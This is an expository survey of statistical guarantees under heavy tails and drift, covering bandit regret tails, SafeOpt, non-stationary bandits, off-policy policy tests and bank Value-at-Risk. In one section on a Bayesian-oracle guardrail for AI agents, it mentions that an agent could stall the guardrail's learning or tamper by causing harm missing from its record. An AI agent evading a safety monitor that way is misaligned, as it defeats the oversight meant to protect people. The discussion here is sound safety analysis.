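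Expected regret over T rounds can stay logarithmic even when a few runs have very large losses. If the probability that regret exceeds x falls as 1/x, up to x = T, the mean is of order ln T. Suppose two arms give normal rewards with variance 1 and means 0.1 apart. Over a million rounds, the predicted regret of a typical run is about 276, with a standard deviation of about 105. A run in which the algorithm settles on the wrong arm loses up to 100,000. Such runs are rare, but they dominate any measure that gives extra weight to large losses. The mean squared regret, for example, grows almost in proportion to T.

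For normal rewards, a short calculation shows where the tail comes from. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true means of the best and second-best arms.

1. Suppose the best arm's early rewards happen to average z, which is below μ₂.
2. The algorithm then tries that arm only about n = 2σ² ln T/(μ₂ − z)² times in T rounds, where σ² is the variance it assumes.
3. If the true variance is σ₀², the probability that n independent rewards average as little as z is about exp(−n(μ₁ − z)²/2σ₀²).
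4. Substituting n turns this into T^(−κ), with κ = (σ²/σ₀²) · ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))².
5. The further z lies below both means, the closer the last factor comes to 1. The likeliest route to a very large regret therefore has κ = σ²/σ₀², which is 1 if the assumed variance is correct.

Very large regret therefore requires only about ln T bad rewards from the best arm, because the algorithm then almost stops trying it. Overrating a worse arm corrects itself, because the algorithm keeps choosing that arm and collecting evidence about it. For this error to cause very large regret, the arm would have to give unusually high rewards in a number of rounds proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with very large regret, the estimates for the worse arms are almost always accurate, and the algorithm has underrated the best one.

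### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent σ²/σ₀² falls from 1 to 1/2. The expected regret then grows roughly like the square root of T or faster, instead of like ln T. This happens even though the rewards are still normal and independent, and the algorithm's only mistake is the variance it assumes.

Dependence between rewards does the same damage even when the algorithm knows their variance exactly. Suppose each arm's rewards follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5, so that neighbouring rewards have a correlation of 0.5. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail exponent is then at most (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 1/3. This is the reciprocal of the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance of a long average. Expected regret over T rounds grows at least roughly like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the chance of losing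 a fixed fraction of the possible reward over a million rounds is one in a million if the assumptions hold, one in 1,000 if the variance is twice the assumed value, and at least one in 100 with this correlation.

When rewards are 0 or 1, a streak of failures is enough. In the table below, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time in the long run and the second-best arm 70%. Fan and Glynn keep the 80% fixed and make the best arm's results more persistent.

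| Success rate after a failure | Success rate after a success | Correlation of neighbouring rewards | Tail exponent of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.34 |
| 70% | 82.5% | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 85% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.375 | 0.58 |

The exponents depend on how many failures in a row make KL-UCB abandon the best arm for the rest of the run. KL-UCB, which assumes independent rewards, does this once an arm with a 70% success rate would have about a 1/T chance of failing that many times in a row. For a million rounds, that takes 11 or 12 failures, since 0.3^11.5 is about one in a million. If the rewards are independent, the best arm fails that often in a row with a probability of about 0.2^11.5, or one in 100 million. In the last row, each failure is followed by another half the time, so the probability is nearer 0.5^11.5, or about one in 3,000. The result is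 worse when the gap between the arms is smaller. With a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10, the last exponent is 0.49.

These results hold on a logarithmic scale, so they give the power of x or T but not the constant in front. The probabilities above could therefore be off by a sizeable factor, although Fan and Glynn report that the formulas were accurate in simulations over fairly short runs. The theory also covers only short-range dependence, and only rewards whose process advances when the learner plays the arm. Under long memory, the factor that inflates the variance has no upper limit, which suggests an exponent near zero, but the theorems do not cover that case.

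### Two ways to make large regret rarer

The simplest fix is to explore more. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB to require 1+b times as much evidence before abandoning an arm. For normal rewards, this is the same as assuming a variance 1+b times as large, which widens the margin by a factor of √(1+b). When the model is correct, the tail exponent becomes at least 1+b. With b = 1, the learner in the binary example abandons the best arm only after about 23 straight failures, and the exponent in the last row of the table doubles to about 1.15.

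The modified algorithm also multiplies the expected regret by 1+b. Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm that achieves such a tail on every problem must have at least that much expected regret. The increase is modest, since the regret still grows like ln T. But someone has to choose b, and the choice depends on how wrong the assumptions might be. The modified algorithm keeps its logarithmic regret for all sub-Gaussian rewards with a variance factor of up to (1+b)σ², and for Markov chains whose persistence stays below a limit that rises with b. For more general dependent rewards, the simulations look encouraging, but there is no proof.

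Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, go further and make the probability of a very large regret fall exponentially. For an arm that the learner has tried n times, the usual margin is σ√(η ln T/n), where η is a tuning constant. They replace it by

σ√(ηT ln T)/n,

which is √(T/n) times as wide. In a run of a million rounds, the new margin is 100 times the usual one after 100 tries and 10 times after 10,000 tries. Under the usual margin, a dozen bad rewards can make the best arm look hopeless. Under the new one, its rewards must fall short by a total of order √(T ln T), however few tries it has had. The probability of losing a fixed fraction of the possible reward is then at most about exp(−c√T) for some constant c.

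The worst-case expected regret is still of order √(T ln T), as with the usual margin, but the learner is slower on easy problems. With two arms, it alternates between them for roughly the first √T rounds even if one is obviously better, so its regret is a multiple of something closer to √T when it could have been a multiple of ln T. For a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose expected regret on each fixed problem grows more slowly than every power of T, the probability of very large regret can't fall exponentially in any power of T. This result also applies to robust UCB, so an estimator that resists extreme rewards does not by itself prevent very large regret.

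With the new margin, understating σ changes the constants but not the exponential form of the tail, whereas the same error can make the usual algorithms' expected regret grow almost in proportion to T. The guarantee also holds for every δ at once, while standard high-probability bounds for bandits hold only for the δ that the user chose before the run. However, the proofs assume independent, sub-Gaussian noise, so they allow for a wrong variance but not for correlated or heavy-tailed rewards.

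### Searching for a better setting without trying an unsafe one

Regret measures the reward a learner failed to collect, but in some applications a single bad action is unacceptable, such as tuning a drone's controller or adjusting a deep brain stimulation device. Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for such problems in 2015, and many variants have followed.

SafeOpt looks for the setting x with the highest performance f(x), and it should never try one whose performance is below a threshold h. It starts with a few settings that the user knows to be safe and repeats four steps:

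1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model of an unknown curve that gives an estimate m(x) and an uncertainty s(x) at every setting.
2. Form the interval m(x) ± β · s(x), where the multiplier β is large enough for the intervals to contain the true curve at all settings and all steps with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Add to the safe set every setting that must be above h, given the lower ends of the intervals and a known limit on how steeply f can change.
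4. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or might help to enlarge the safe set, try the one with the widest interval.

The safety guarantee depends entirely on the multiplier β. A valid β is the sum of two terms. The first depends on δ and on the measurement noise, which must be sub-Gaussian with a known factor. The second is an upper limit on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions defined by the model's smoothness assumptions. Roughly, the norm is larger for curves that are taller or more jagged.

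Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every existing implementation had replaced the valid multiplier with a rule of thumb such as β = 2, 3 or 4. Two standard deviations (β = 2) cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but that figure applies to one setting at one time. SafeOpt needs the whole curve to stay inside the intervals throughout the search.

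The test of the shortcut used favourable conditions, with independent normal noise, a model that matched the true curve's smoothness and a correct limit on the curve's slope. SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on the same curve, whose norm was 10, from random safe starting points.

| Multiplier β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula with the true norm, δ = 1% | 0 |
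| Valid formula with the norm understated as 2.5, δ = 1% | 1,338 |

With δ = 1%, about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. A separate test fitted 100 different curves to 10,000 random data sets each and checked whether the intervals with β = 2 contained the curve. The intervals failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between curves. Success with the shortcut on one problem is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

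Heavy tails and dependence played no part in these failures. The last row of the table is more worrying, because a user who follows the theory exactly still has to supply the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that lets an engineer turn ordinary knowledge about a machine into a numerical limit on it. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because intervals that are too wide can leave SafeOpt with no new setting it is allowed to try. The search then stops, so it collects no more data that could show the guess was too high.

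### Heavy-tailed measurement noise

The formula for β needs a sub-Gaussian factor, which heavy-tailed noise doesn't have. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) proposes a replacement for that factor. Before each step, its algorithm draws artificial noise values from the noise distribution and takes the largest absolute value as a limit on the real measurement error. Scenario theory gives the number of draws. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needs 71 draws at the first step and 171 at the 200th to give 99.9% confidence, over all steps together, that each limit has at most a 10% chance of being too low. It then computes β from the accumulated limits.

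In the heavy-tailed example, the noise at setting a is |a|/5 times a variable with Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The standard intervals led to an unsafe trial, while the new ones kept the search safe. This is weak evidence about heavy tails, because the distribution has a tail index of 10, far from the cases where an ordinary average becomes unreliable. The standard method also ran with a sub-Gaussian factor of 0.00001, although the noise at a = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than 20,000 times as large. With the noise understated that much, the method could fail even with thin tails.

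The guarantee has gaps as well. The 10% applies to each measurement separately, but the interval after 200 steps depends on all 200 errors, and the proof does not show how the chance of a problem stays at 10% for the whole run. The algorithm also needs the exact RKHS norm and the ability to draw from the true noise distribution. Anyone who can draw from that distribution already knows its tail, which cannot be learned from a record of ordinary length. Tokmak and colleagues also do not prove that the search always ends. For some kinds of noise, β could grow so fast that the intervals never become narrow enough.

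### Replacing the norm with something an engineer might know

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the statistical model out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs two numbers: a limit L on how fast the performance can change per unit of distance between settings, and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a measurement y at setting x, it treats another setting x′ as safe if

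y − E − L · (distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the measured performance at setting x is y = 10, the measurement error is at most E = 1, and the slope is at most L = 2. Then every setting x′ within 4.5 units of x is safe, because the true performance at x is at least y − E = 9 and can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′, which is at most 9.

This guarantee involves no probability, and its proof does not assume that the errors are independent. They could have long memory, or an adversary could choose them, and the settings would still be safe as long as every error stayed within E. Heavy tails can break the guarantee because no E is large enough if the noise has no upper limit, and an E based on the largest error so far may be too small for the next one.

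The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so users can tune β freely to speed up the search. It performed well in experiments, but SafeOpt's proof of eventually finding the best reachable setting no longer applies.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and E are usually unknown too. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, accept that practitioners must judge these assumptions case by case, and suggest that physical knowledge or detailed simulations could supply the slope limit L. They claim that an engineer can understand what L and E mean and argue about their values, which is hardly possible for the norm.

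The other response is to estimate the norm from the data. *PACSBO* reports that the norm of the fitted curve approaches the true norm from below, so using it as the estimate would make the intervals too narrow. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm generates many random curves that agree with the measurements so far, computes their norms, and uses one of the largest. The paper proves that the search is then safe with high probability, and reports successful tests in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep upright.

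The proof assumes that the true norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the artificial curves. The measurements cannot confirm this, because a smooth curve and one with a cliff just outside the explored region fit them equally well. The search makes the problem worse by collecting data only where it predicts the system is safe. *PACSBO* notes that performance may change most abruptly in the unsafe regions, where the system can become unstable. The estimate therefore comes mostly from the gentle part of the curve, although safety at the edge depends on the steep part.

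### A guardrail that rejects actions with too high a bound on harm

SafeOpt deals with a few numerical settings. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* whether a similar check could restrain a general AI agent. Before the agent acts, a guardrail would compute an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm and reject the action if the bound were too high. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. The guardrail doesn't have to try a dangerous action to learn about it, provided that other data contain enough information about how the world works.

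The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues uses a list of theories, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every action. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. This is a compromise between averaging the theories' predictions and using the most pessimistic one. Averaging would not be safe, because the true theory might be in a minority that predicts harm. Using the most pessimistic prediction would be safe, but some theory on a long list will predict disaster from almost anything.

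Suppose a system takes its prediction of harm from the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. If observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, this prediction is provably never below the true probability of harm from some point on. The proof requires a finite or countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to 1, so its product eventually exceeds that of any theory that predicts less harm.

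The theorem doesn't show when that point comes. Suppose the true rate of harm from an action is 0.1%, the rate under a rival theory is 0.05%, and the prior favours the rival by 100 to 1. The guardrail will use the rival's rate until the odds favour the rival by only 2 to 1. If the theories differ only in this rate, and the data are independent cases, each either harmful or not, that takes about 20,000 cases on average. Until then the bound is half the true risk. The user couldn't detect the error from the guardrail's output, because they don't know which theory is true.

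Independence is also an unlikely assumption for an agent, whose actions affect what it observes next. In a summary of the work, Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the case without independence as more ambitious but more realistic. Here the result is in one way stronger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every moment from the start, so there is no unknown waiting time. The argument uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies the confidence sequences for heavy-tailed losses:

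1. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability behaves like the wealth of a bettor in a game that is never favourable.
2. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory therefore never falls to δ times its prior or below.
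4. The true theory's product of posterior probability and predicted harm can't exceed the highest product on the list. Dividing that highest product by δ times the true theory's prior therefore gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

The division in the last step makes the bound very loose. Suppose δ is 1% and the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000. The guardrail must then multiply the highest product by 100,000. If it rejects every action whose bound exceeds 1%, a single theory that predicts certain harm can block an action if its posterior probability is above one in 10 million. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it usually leaves a smaller prior for each theory, which makes the bound even looser. The user also has to estimate the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true, and an estimate that is too high makes the bound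 too low.

More data may not help, because without independence the posterior probability of the true theory need not approach 1, and Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it does not. An agent could keep producing observations that two theories predict equally well while the guardrail keeps rejecting the action that would distinguish them. They also discuss tampering, in which an agent might find a way to cause harm that does not appear in the record the guardrail uses to learn about harm.

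The experiments used toy settings small enough to calculate the posterior probabilities exactly. In a realistic AI system, a neural network would have to approximate them, and the theorems do not cover the approximation error.

The second theorem allows any form of dependence, including long memory, and any kind of tail. But the list of theories must include, from the beginning, the true theory, with that dependence and that tail. If every theory on the list assumes fixed rules and the rules then change, the proof no longer applies.

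## Can a guarantee hold while the environment changes?

When an environment changes, old data become misleading, so an estimate of current conditions has to rely on recent data. A longer stretch of data averages out more noise but includes staler observations. Suppose that observations are independent with standard deviation σ, and that their mean moves by at most v per step. An average over the last w observations then typically differs from the current mean by no more than about

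vw + σ/√w.

The first term comes from stale data and the second from noise. Their sum is smallest at w = (σ/2v)^(2/3). For v = 0.001 and σ = 1, the best window is about 63 observations, and the error is about 0.19. The error stays near that level however long the system runs, whereas in a fixed environment a million observations would reduce it to 0.001.

A window of 63 runs has only about a 6% chance of including a 1-in-1,000 failure. By the rule of three, 63 clean runs give an upper bound of about 4.8% on the failure rate. A window of 3,000 clean runs lowers the bound to 0.1%, but this bound applies to the average rate over the window. If the rate can rise by up to one in 1.5 million with each run, the bound on the current rate is 0.2%.

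Heavy tails make the compromise worse. For a loss with a bounded moment of order 1+ε, the noise in a robust estimate shrinks only like w^(−ε/(1+ε)). With the scale of the noise set to 1 and other constants left out, a drift of 0.001 per step gives:

| ε | Best window | Error | Reduction in drift needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 0.19 | 8 times slower |
| 0.5 | 78 | 0.31 | 16 times slower |
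| 0.2 | 80 | 0.56 | 128 times slower |

In a fixed environment, a tester can make up for a heavy tail by collecting more data. If the environment drifts, the earlier data are out of date by the time the tester has collected enough. For a Pareto loss with α = 1.5, the largest 1/63 of losses contribute a quarter of the mean, and a window of 63 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### Bandits that forget

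*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies two versions of UCB that limit the influence of old rewards. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ rounds. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by γ, a factor slightly below 1, in each round, so its effective memory is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The analysis assumes bounded, independent rewards whose distributions stay fixed between abrupt changes.

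Forgetting leads to wrong choices even when nothing changes, because the learner has to keep retrying bad arms as its evidence about them fades. Over T rounds, the number of these retries is proportional to T(1 − γ). After each change, remembered evidence may make the estimates so poor that the learner picks a wrong arm in every round for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. With N changes, these two sources of wrong choices balance at a memory of about √(T/N) rounds. The number of wrong choices then grows like √(NT), up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the gap between the arms. For 10 changes in a million rounds, the memory should be about 316 rounds, before constants. The user has to know N to set the memory this way.

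A learner that is too efficient in a fixed environment does badly in a changing one. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a policy has logarithmic regret when nothing changes, its regret is at least of order T/ln T when there are breakpoints. Such a policy tries a bad arm only about ln T times in T rounds, so it may not notice for a long time that the arm has become the best. For a million rounds, T/ln T is about 72,000, while √T is 1,000. The same sparse exploration lets a dozen unlucky rewards ruin a whole run when nothing changes.

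Counting changes doesn't suit an environment that drifts a little all the time. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) allows any number of changes but limits their total size. Its variation budget V caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any arm's mean reward. A budget of 3 could cover a slow drift over the whole run or larger changes in the first third of the run.

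With K arms and T rounds, every learner's worst-case regret is at least a constant times (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Wei and Srivastava (2021) explain this rate with an example in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*. The figures below are for two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, with constants omitted.

1. Divide the run into periods of K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, here about 12,600.
2. In each period, make one arm better than the rest by √(K/12,600), or about 0.013. The period is too short for the learner to identify that arm reliably.
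3. The learner therefore loses about √(K · 12,600), or 160, in each period.
4. Switch the best arm unpredictably between periods. There are about 79 periods, so the total regret is about 12,600, compared with 1,400 in a fixed environment.

When regret is of order T^(2/3), the regret per round tends to zero. This requires V to grow more slowly than T, so the average drift per round must also tend to zero. If the means keep drifting by v per round, V equals vT, and the lower bound becomes a constant times (Kv)^(1/3) · T. The regret per round then never falls below a fixed level, which depends on the cube root of the drift, like the error in the window example.

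Wei and Srivastava prove that restarting the learner after each period and using a sliding window both reach the best possible rate. Discounting falls short by up to a factor of ln T because it never discards old data completely. All three methods require V/T to be known in advance, and a user can't read it directly off the rewards. In an example from *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026), an arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its reward changes in about half of all rounds even though its mean stays constant.

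### When the amount of change is unknown

In reinforcement learning, the effects of actions can change as well as the rewards. Data from different times may then combine into a model of the environment that was never true. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) reports that this creates a difficulty for the usual optimism of UCB methods that does not arise in bandits. Its algorithm uses a sliding window and widens the confidence intervals, which makes the learner even more optimistic. The algorithm needs separate budgets for changes in rewards and in transitions, but a second algorithm can tune it without knowing them. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) lists the regret as order V^(1/4) · T^(3/4).

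Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, turns an ordinary learner into one that works in a changing environment. It starts copies of the learner at random times and with different planned durations. In each round, it follows and updates only the active copy with the shortest planned duration. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and longer ones to detect small changes, which need more data. The method restarts when the results no longer fit a stable environment.

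For bandits and for reinforcement learning in separate episodes, MASTER's regret is at most of order √(NT) or V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. T is the number of rounds, N is the number of stable periods, and V is the total amount of change in the environment. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even if it knows N and V. In reinforcement learning without episodes, MASTER also needs a limit on how hard it is to move between states, or its regret has an extra term of order T^(3/4). The theory assumes that the environment's changes don't respond to the learner, and that rewards have a known range or sub-Gaussian noise.

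A bandit learner can adapt to unknown drift without a worse regret rate, although it can't do so for an unknown tail. But the regret bound still contains N and V, so an operator who doesn't know them can't calculate how much the learner may have lost.

### Heavy-tailed rewards that also drift

Much of the newest work on changing environments still assumes thin tails. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) and *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) both require sub-Gaussian noise in their linear bandits.

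If the mean square of the rewards has a known upper bound, heavy tails do not change the regret rate. Wei and Srivastava combined restarts and sliding windows with an estimator that caps extreme rewards, and proved the same (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) bound. In a simulation with a tail index of 2.5, the robust versions had only slightly lower average regret, but their regret was less likely to be far above the average. Wei and Srivastava found no effective way to combine capping with discounting. The right cap depends on how much evidence the learner currently has, and that amount can fall as well as rise, so the learner would have to store every past reward.

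Infinite variance is harder. Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, give what they believe is the first analysis of regret for this case. If u limits the central moment of order 1+ε, the worst-case regret of any algorithm over N stable periods is at least

(1/25) · (KN)^(ε/(1+ε)) · (uT)^(1/(1+ε)).

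For two arms, 10 periods, a million rounds and u = 1, this is about 180 at ε = 1, 1,100 at ε = 0.5 and 6,600 at ε = 0.2.

One algorithm for bandits with heavy-tailed rewards and changing means runs robust UCB and also tries every arm at regular intervals. Once an arm has enough rewards, the algorithm starts a new Catoni-style confidence sequence with each further reward. If two of an arm's sequences no longer overlap, they can't both contain the same mean, so the algorithm concludes that the mean has changed and restarts. Detecting a change of size g takes on the order of u^(1/ε) · ln T / g^((1+ε)/ε) observations, where u bounds the rewards' moment of order 1+ε and T is the number of rounds. Robust UCB needs the same order of observations to distinguish two arms whose means differ by g. With a heavy enough tail, the environment may change again before the algorithm detects the previous change.

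The regret of this algorithm nearly matches the lower bound, but the proof requires long stable periods. With two arms, finite variance, u = 1 and changes of size 0.1, the constants in the proof require stable periods of about three billion rounds. Genalti and colleagues ran simulations that violated this condition, with only 1,500 rounds and several changes of the best arm. Their algorithm still had lower regret than two standard methods, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary, but the guarantee doesn't cover such runs. The confidence sequences also depend on u and ε, and Genalti and colleagues leave the case where these are unknown to future work.

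In a related problem, a learner can manage without this knowledge. Aggarwal (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, studies online convex optimisation, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a point in a bounded region and then sees a noisy gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. The benchmark is a sequence of points that may move over time. Up to constants, the best possible expected regret is

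G·D·√(TΛ) + σ·D·T^(1/(1+ε)) · Λ^(ε/(1+ε)),

unless this exceeds G·D·T, the most that the learner can lose. G limits the true gradient, σ is the scale of the noise, D is the diameter of the region, and Λ is 1 plus the total distance that the benchmark moves, divided by D. Movement and heavy tails have the same exponents here as in the bandit lower bound.

Aggarwal's algorithm reaches this rate for each fixed ε above zero without needing G, σ, ε or Λ as inputs. The best time between restarts is about T/Λ whatever the tail, so the algorithm runs one learner for each interval of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and gives more weight to those that do well. One noisy gradient updates all the learners at once. A bandit learner lacks this advantage because it gets no feedback on the arms it doesn't choose.

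These results concern expected regret. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Aggarwal multiplies the noise term by a constant times δ^(−1/(1+ε)) and proves that this dependence on δ is unavoidable under the moment condition. At ε = 0.5, this factor is about 7 for δ = 0.05 and 464 for δ = 0.0001. An operator also needs σ and ε to compute the bound. The noise may depend on the past, but its mean given the past must be zero, which excludes noise with long memory.

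### Why low regret does not make each step safe

Regret adds up losses over a whole run, so it doesn't show when they occur. If each wrong choice adds 1 to regret, a regret of T^(2/3) over a million rounds allows 10,000 wrong choices, which could all come in a row after a single change. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) identifies the delay in detecting a change as one of the two main sources of regret. Data from before the change bias the learner's estimate until it raises an alarm.

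To find out whether a bad arm has improved, a learner has to keep trying it, which may be dangerous in a safety-critical application. SafeOpt avoids risky actions, but it assumes that the performance curve is fixed, so it can keep using a setting that has become unsafe since it was last measured.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

An operator can reduce the risk by testing a new policy on logged data before using it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a lower confidence bound on the performance of a new policy from records of an old one. They call each recorded sequence of situations and actions a trajectory, and scale its total reward, the return, to between 0 and 1.

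Importance sampling multiplies each return by a weight, which is the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions divided by the probability under the old one. If the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, the average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. But the weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step, so if the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight is 2^20, or about a million. Reweighting can therefore give returns between 0 and 1 a very long upper tail.

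In one test, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 trajectories from a standard simulation in which a car must climb out of a valley. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Since Hoeffding's inequality depends on the possible range, it gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000 on the mean, which can't be negative. A bound that also uses the observed variance gave −129,703.

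They solved this problem by capping the weighted returns, which still gives a valid lower limit on the mean because the returns can't be negative. They chose the cap with one twentieth of the data and used the rest to compute a lower limit of 0.154. The method can't give an upper limit on the mean of a loss that has no known maximum.

Thomas and colleagues also evaluated a new policy for choosing advertisements, in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one 0.086. The 95% lower limit for the new policy was 0.077 after two million trajectories, just above the old policy's average, and 0.0803 after five million.

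These guarantees assume that the future resembles the log. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a follow-up that uses these bounds to choose new policies, warns that its guarantees are otherwise "only approximate". It adds that companies often retrain advertising policies daily to keep up with change. At 300,000 visitors a day, though, two million trajectories take about a week to collect. If users' interests change during that week, additional data narrow the interval around an outdated value.

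Repeated updates weaken the guarantee even in a fixed environment. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally stated that over k rounds of updating, the chance of accepting a policy below the required standard was at most 2δ, where δ is the error probability allowed in each test. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, each test would need δ = 0.25%.

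### Testing an update under drift

To compare policies under drift, an operator has to predict how both will perform when the new one takes over. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) show that a simple limit on how fast the environment changes is usually not enough to make this prediction useful. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner discounts future rewards by 1% per step, and the transition probabilities from each state shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes. The resulting bound lets a policy's performance change by up to 9.9 per episode on a scale from −100 to 100, so after about 20 episodes it allows almost any performance. They also give an example in which performance changes by exactly as much as the bound's formula allows, so the formula cannot be tightened in general.

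They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, sets aside part of the data to choose a candidate policy and tests it on the rest:

1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate how well the candidate and the current policy would have performed at that time.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each policy's estimates and extend it to the future episode of interest.
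3. Create many artificial histories by randomly flipping the signs of the deviations from the curve. The spread of the resulting forecasts gives a confidence interval.
4. Switch to the candidate only if the lower limit of its forecast is above the upper limit for the current policy.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. They wanted no more than 5% of updates to perform worse than the original policy. The table gives the actual percentages.

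| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that ignores drift | No safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that ignores drift did worst when the change was slow. Slow change leaves the confidence intervals narrow even though their centres are out of date, whereas fast change makes past performance vary so much that the intervals widen and the system usually keeps the original policy. Chandak and colleagues therefore call slow changes more "deceptive" and reject the common belief that ignoring them is harmless.

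SPIN's failure rate stayed close to the 5% target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. Its theorem guarantees the right coverage only in the limit of infinitely many episodes. In a second simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, performance did not exactly follow the assumed kind of trend, yet SPIN's failure rate remained near the target.

SPIN does not cover sudden breaks, such as damage to a robot or a sensor upgrade, or changes that the system's own actions cause. It also assumes that deviations from the trend are independent. Under long memory, performance can stay high for a long stretch without any trend, and SPIN could wrongly treat that stretch as a lasting improvement. Chandak and colleagues suggest that time-series models with correlated noise could extend the method, and that users should check how well the assumed trend fits before relying on it. Even a good fit to past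 data can't rule out a break between the last logged episode and the first one under the new policy.

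## What did banks learn when their statistical risk limits failed?

Every working day since the 1990s, large banks have computed a statistical limit on their trading losses, called Value-at-Risk (VaR), and compared it with the next day's result. VaR is the loss that a bank should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100, but VaR doesn't indicate how large those losses could be.

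Regulators rely on VaR too. In 1996 they amended the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital. Since January 1998, the economist Philippe Jorion notes, banks have been able to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Records since then show how a widely used confidence limit performs when losses are heavy-tailed, volatile days cluster and markets change.

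### Counting the days when losses exceed the limit

The most common way to compute VaR is historical simulation. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that most of the five large American banks they studied used it. The bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past window, then sets the limit at the loss that only 1% of those days exceed. With five years of data (about 1,250 days), this is roughly the 13th largest loss. Split conformal prediction finds its cutoff in almost the same way, and both methods assume that tomorrow is exchangeable with the days in the record.

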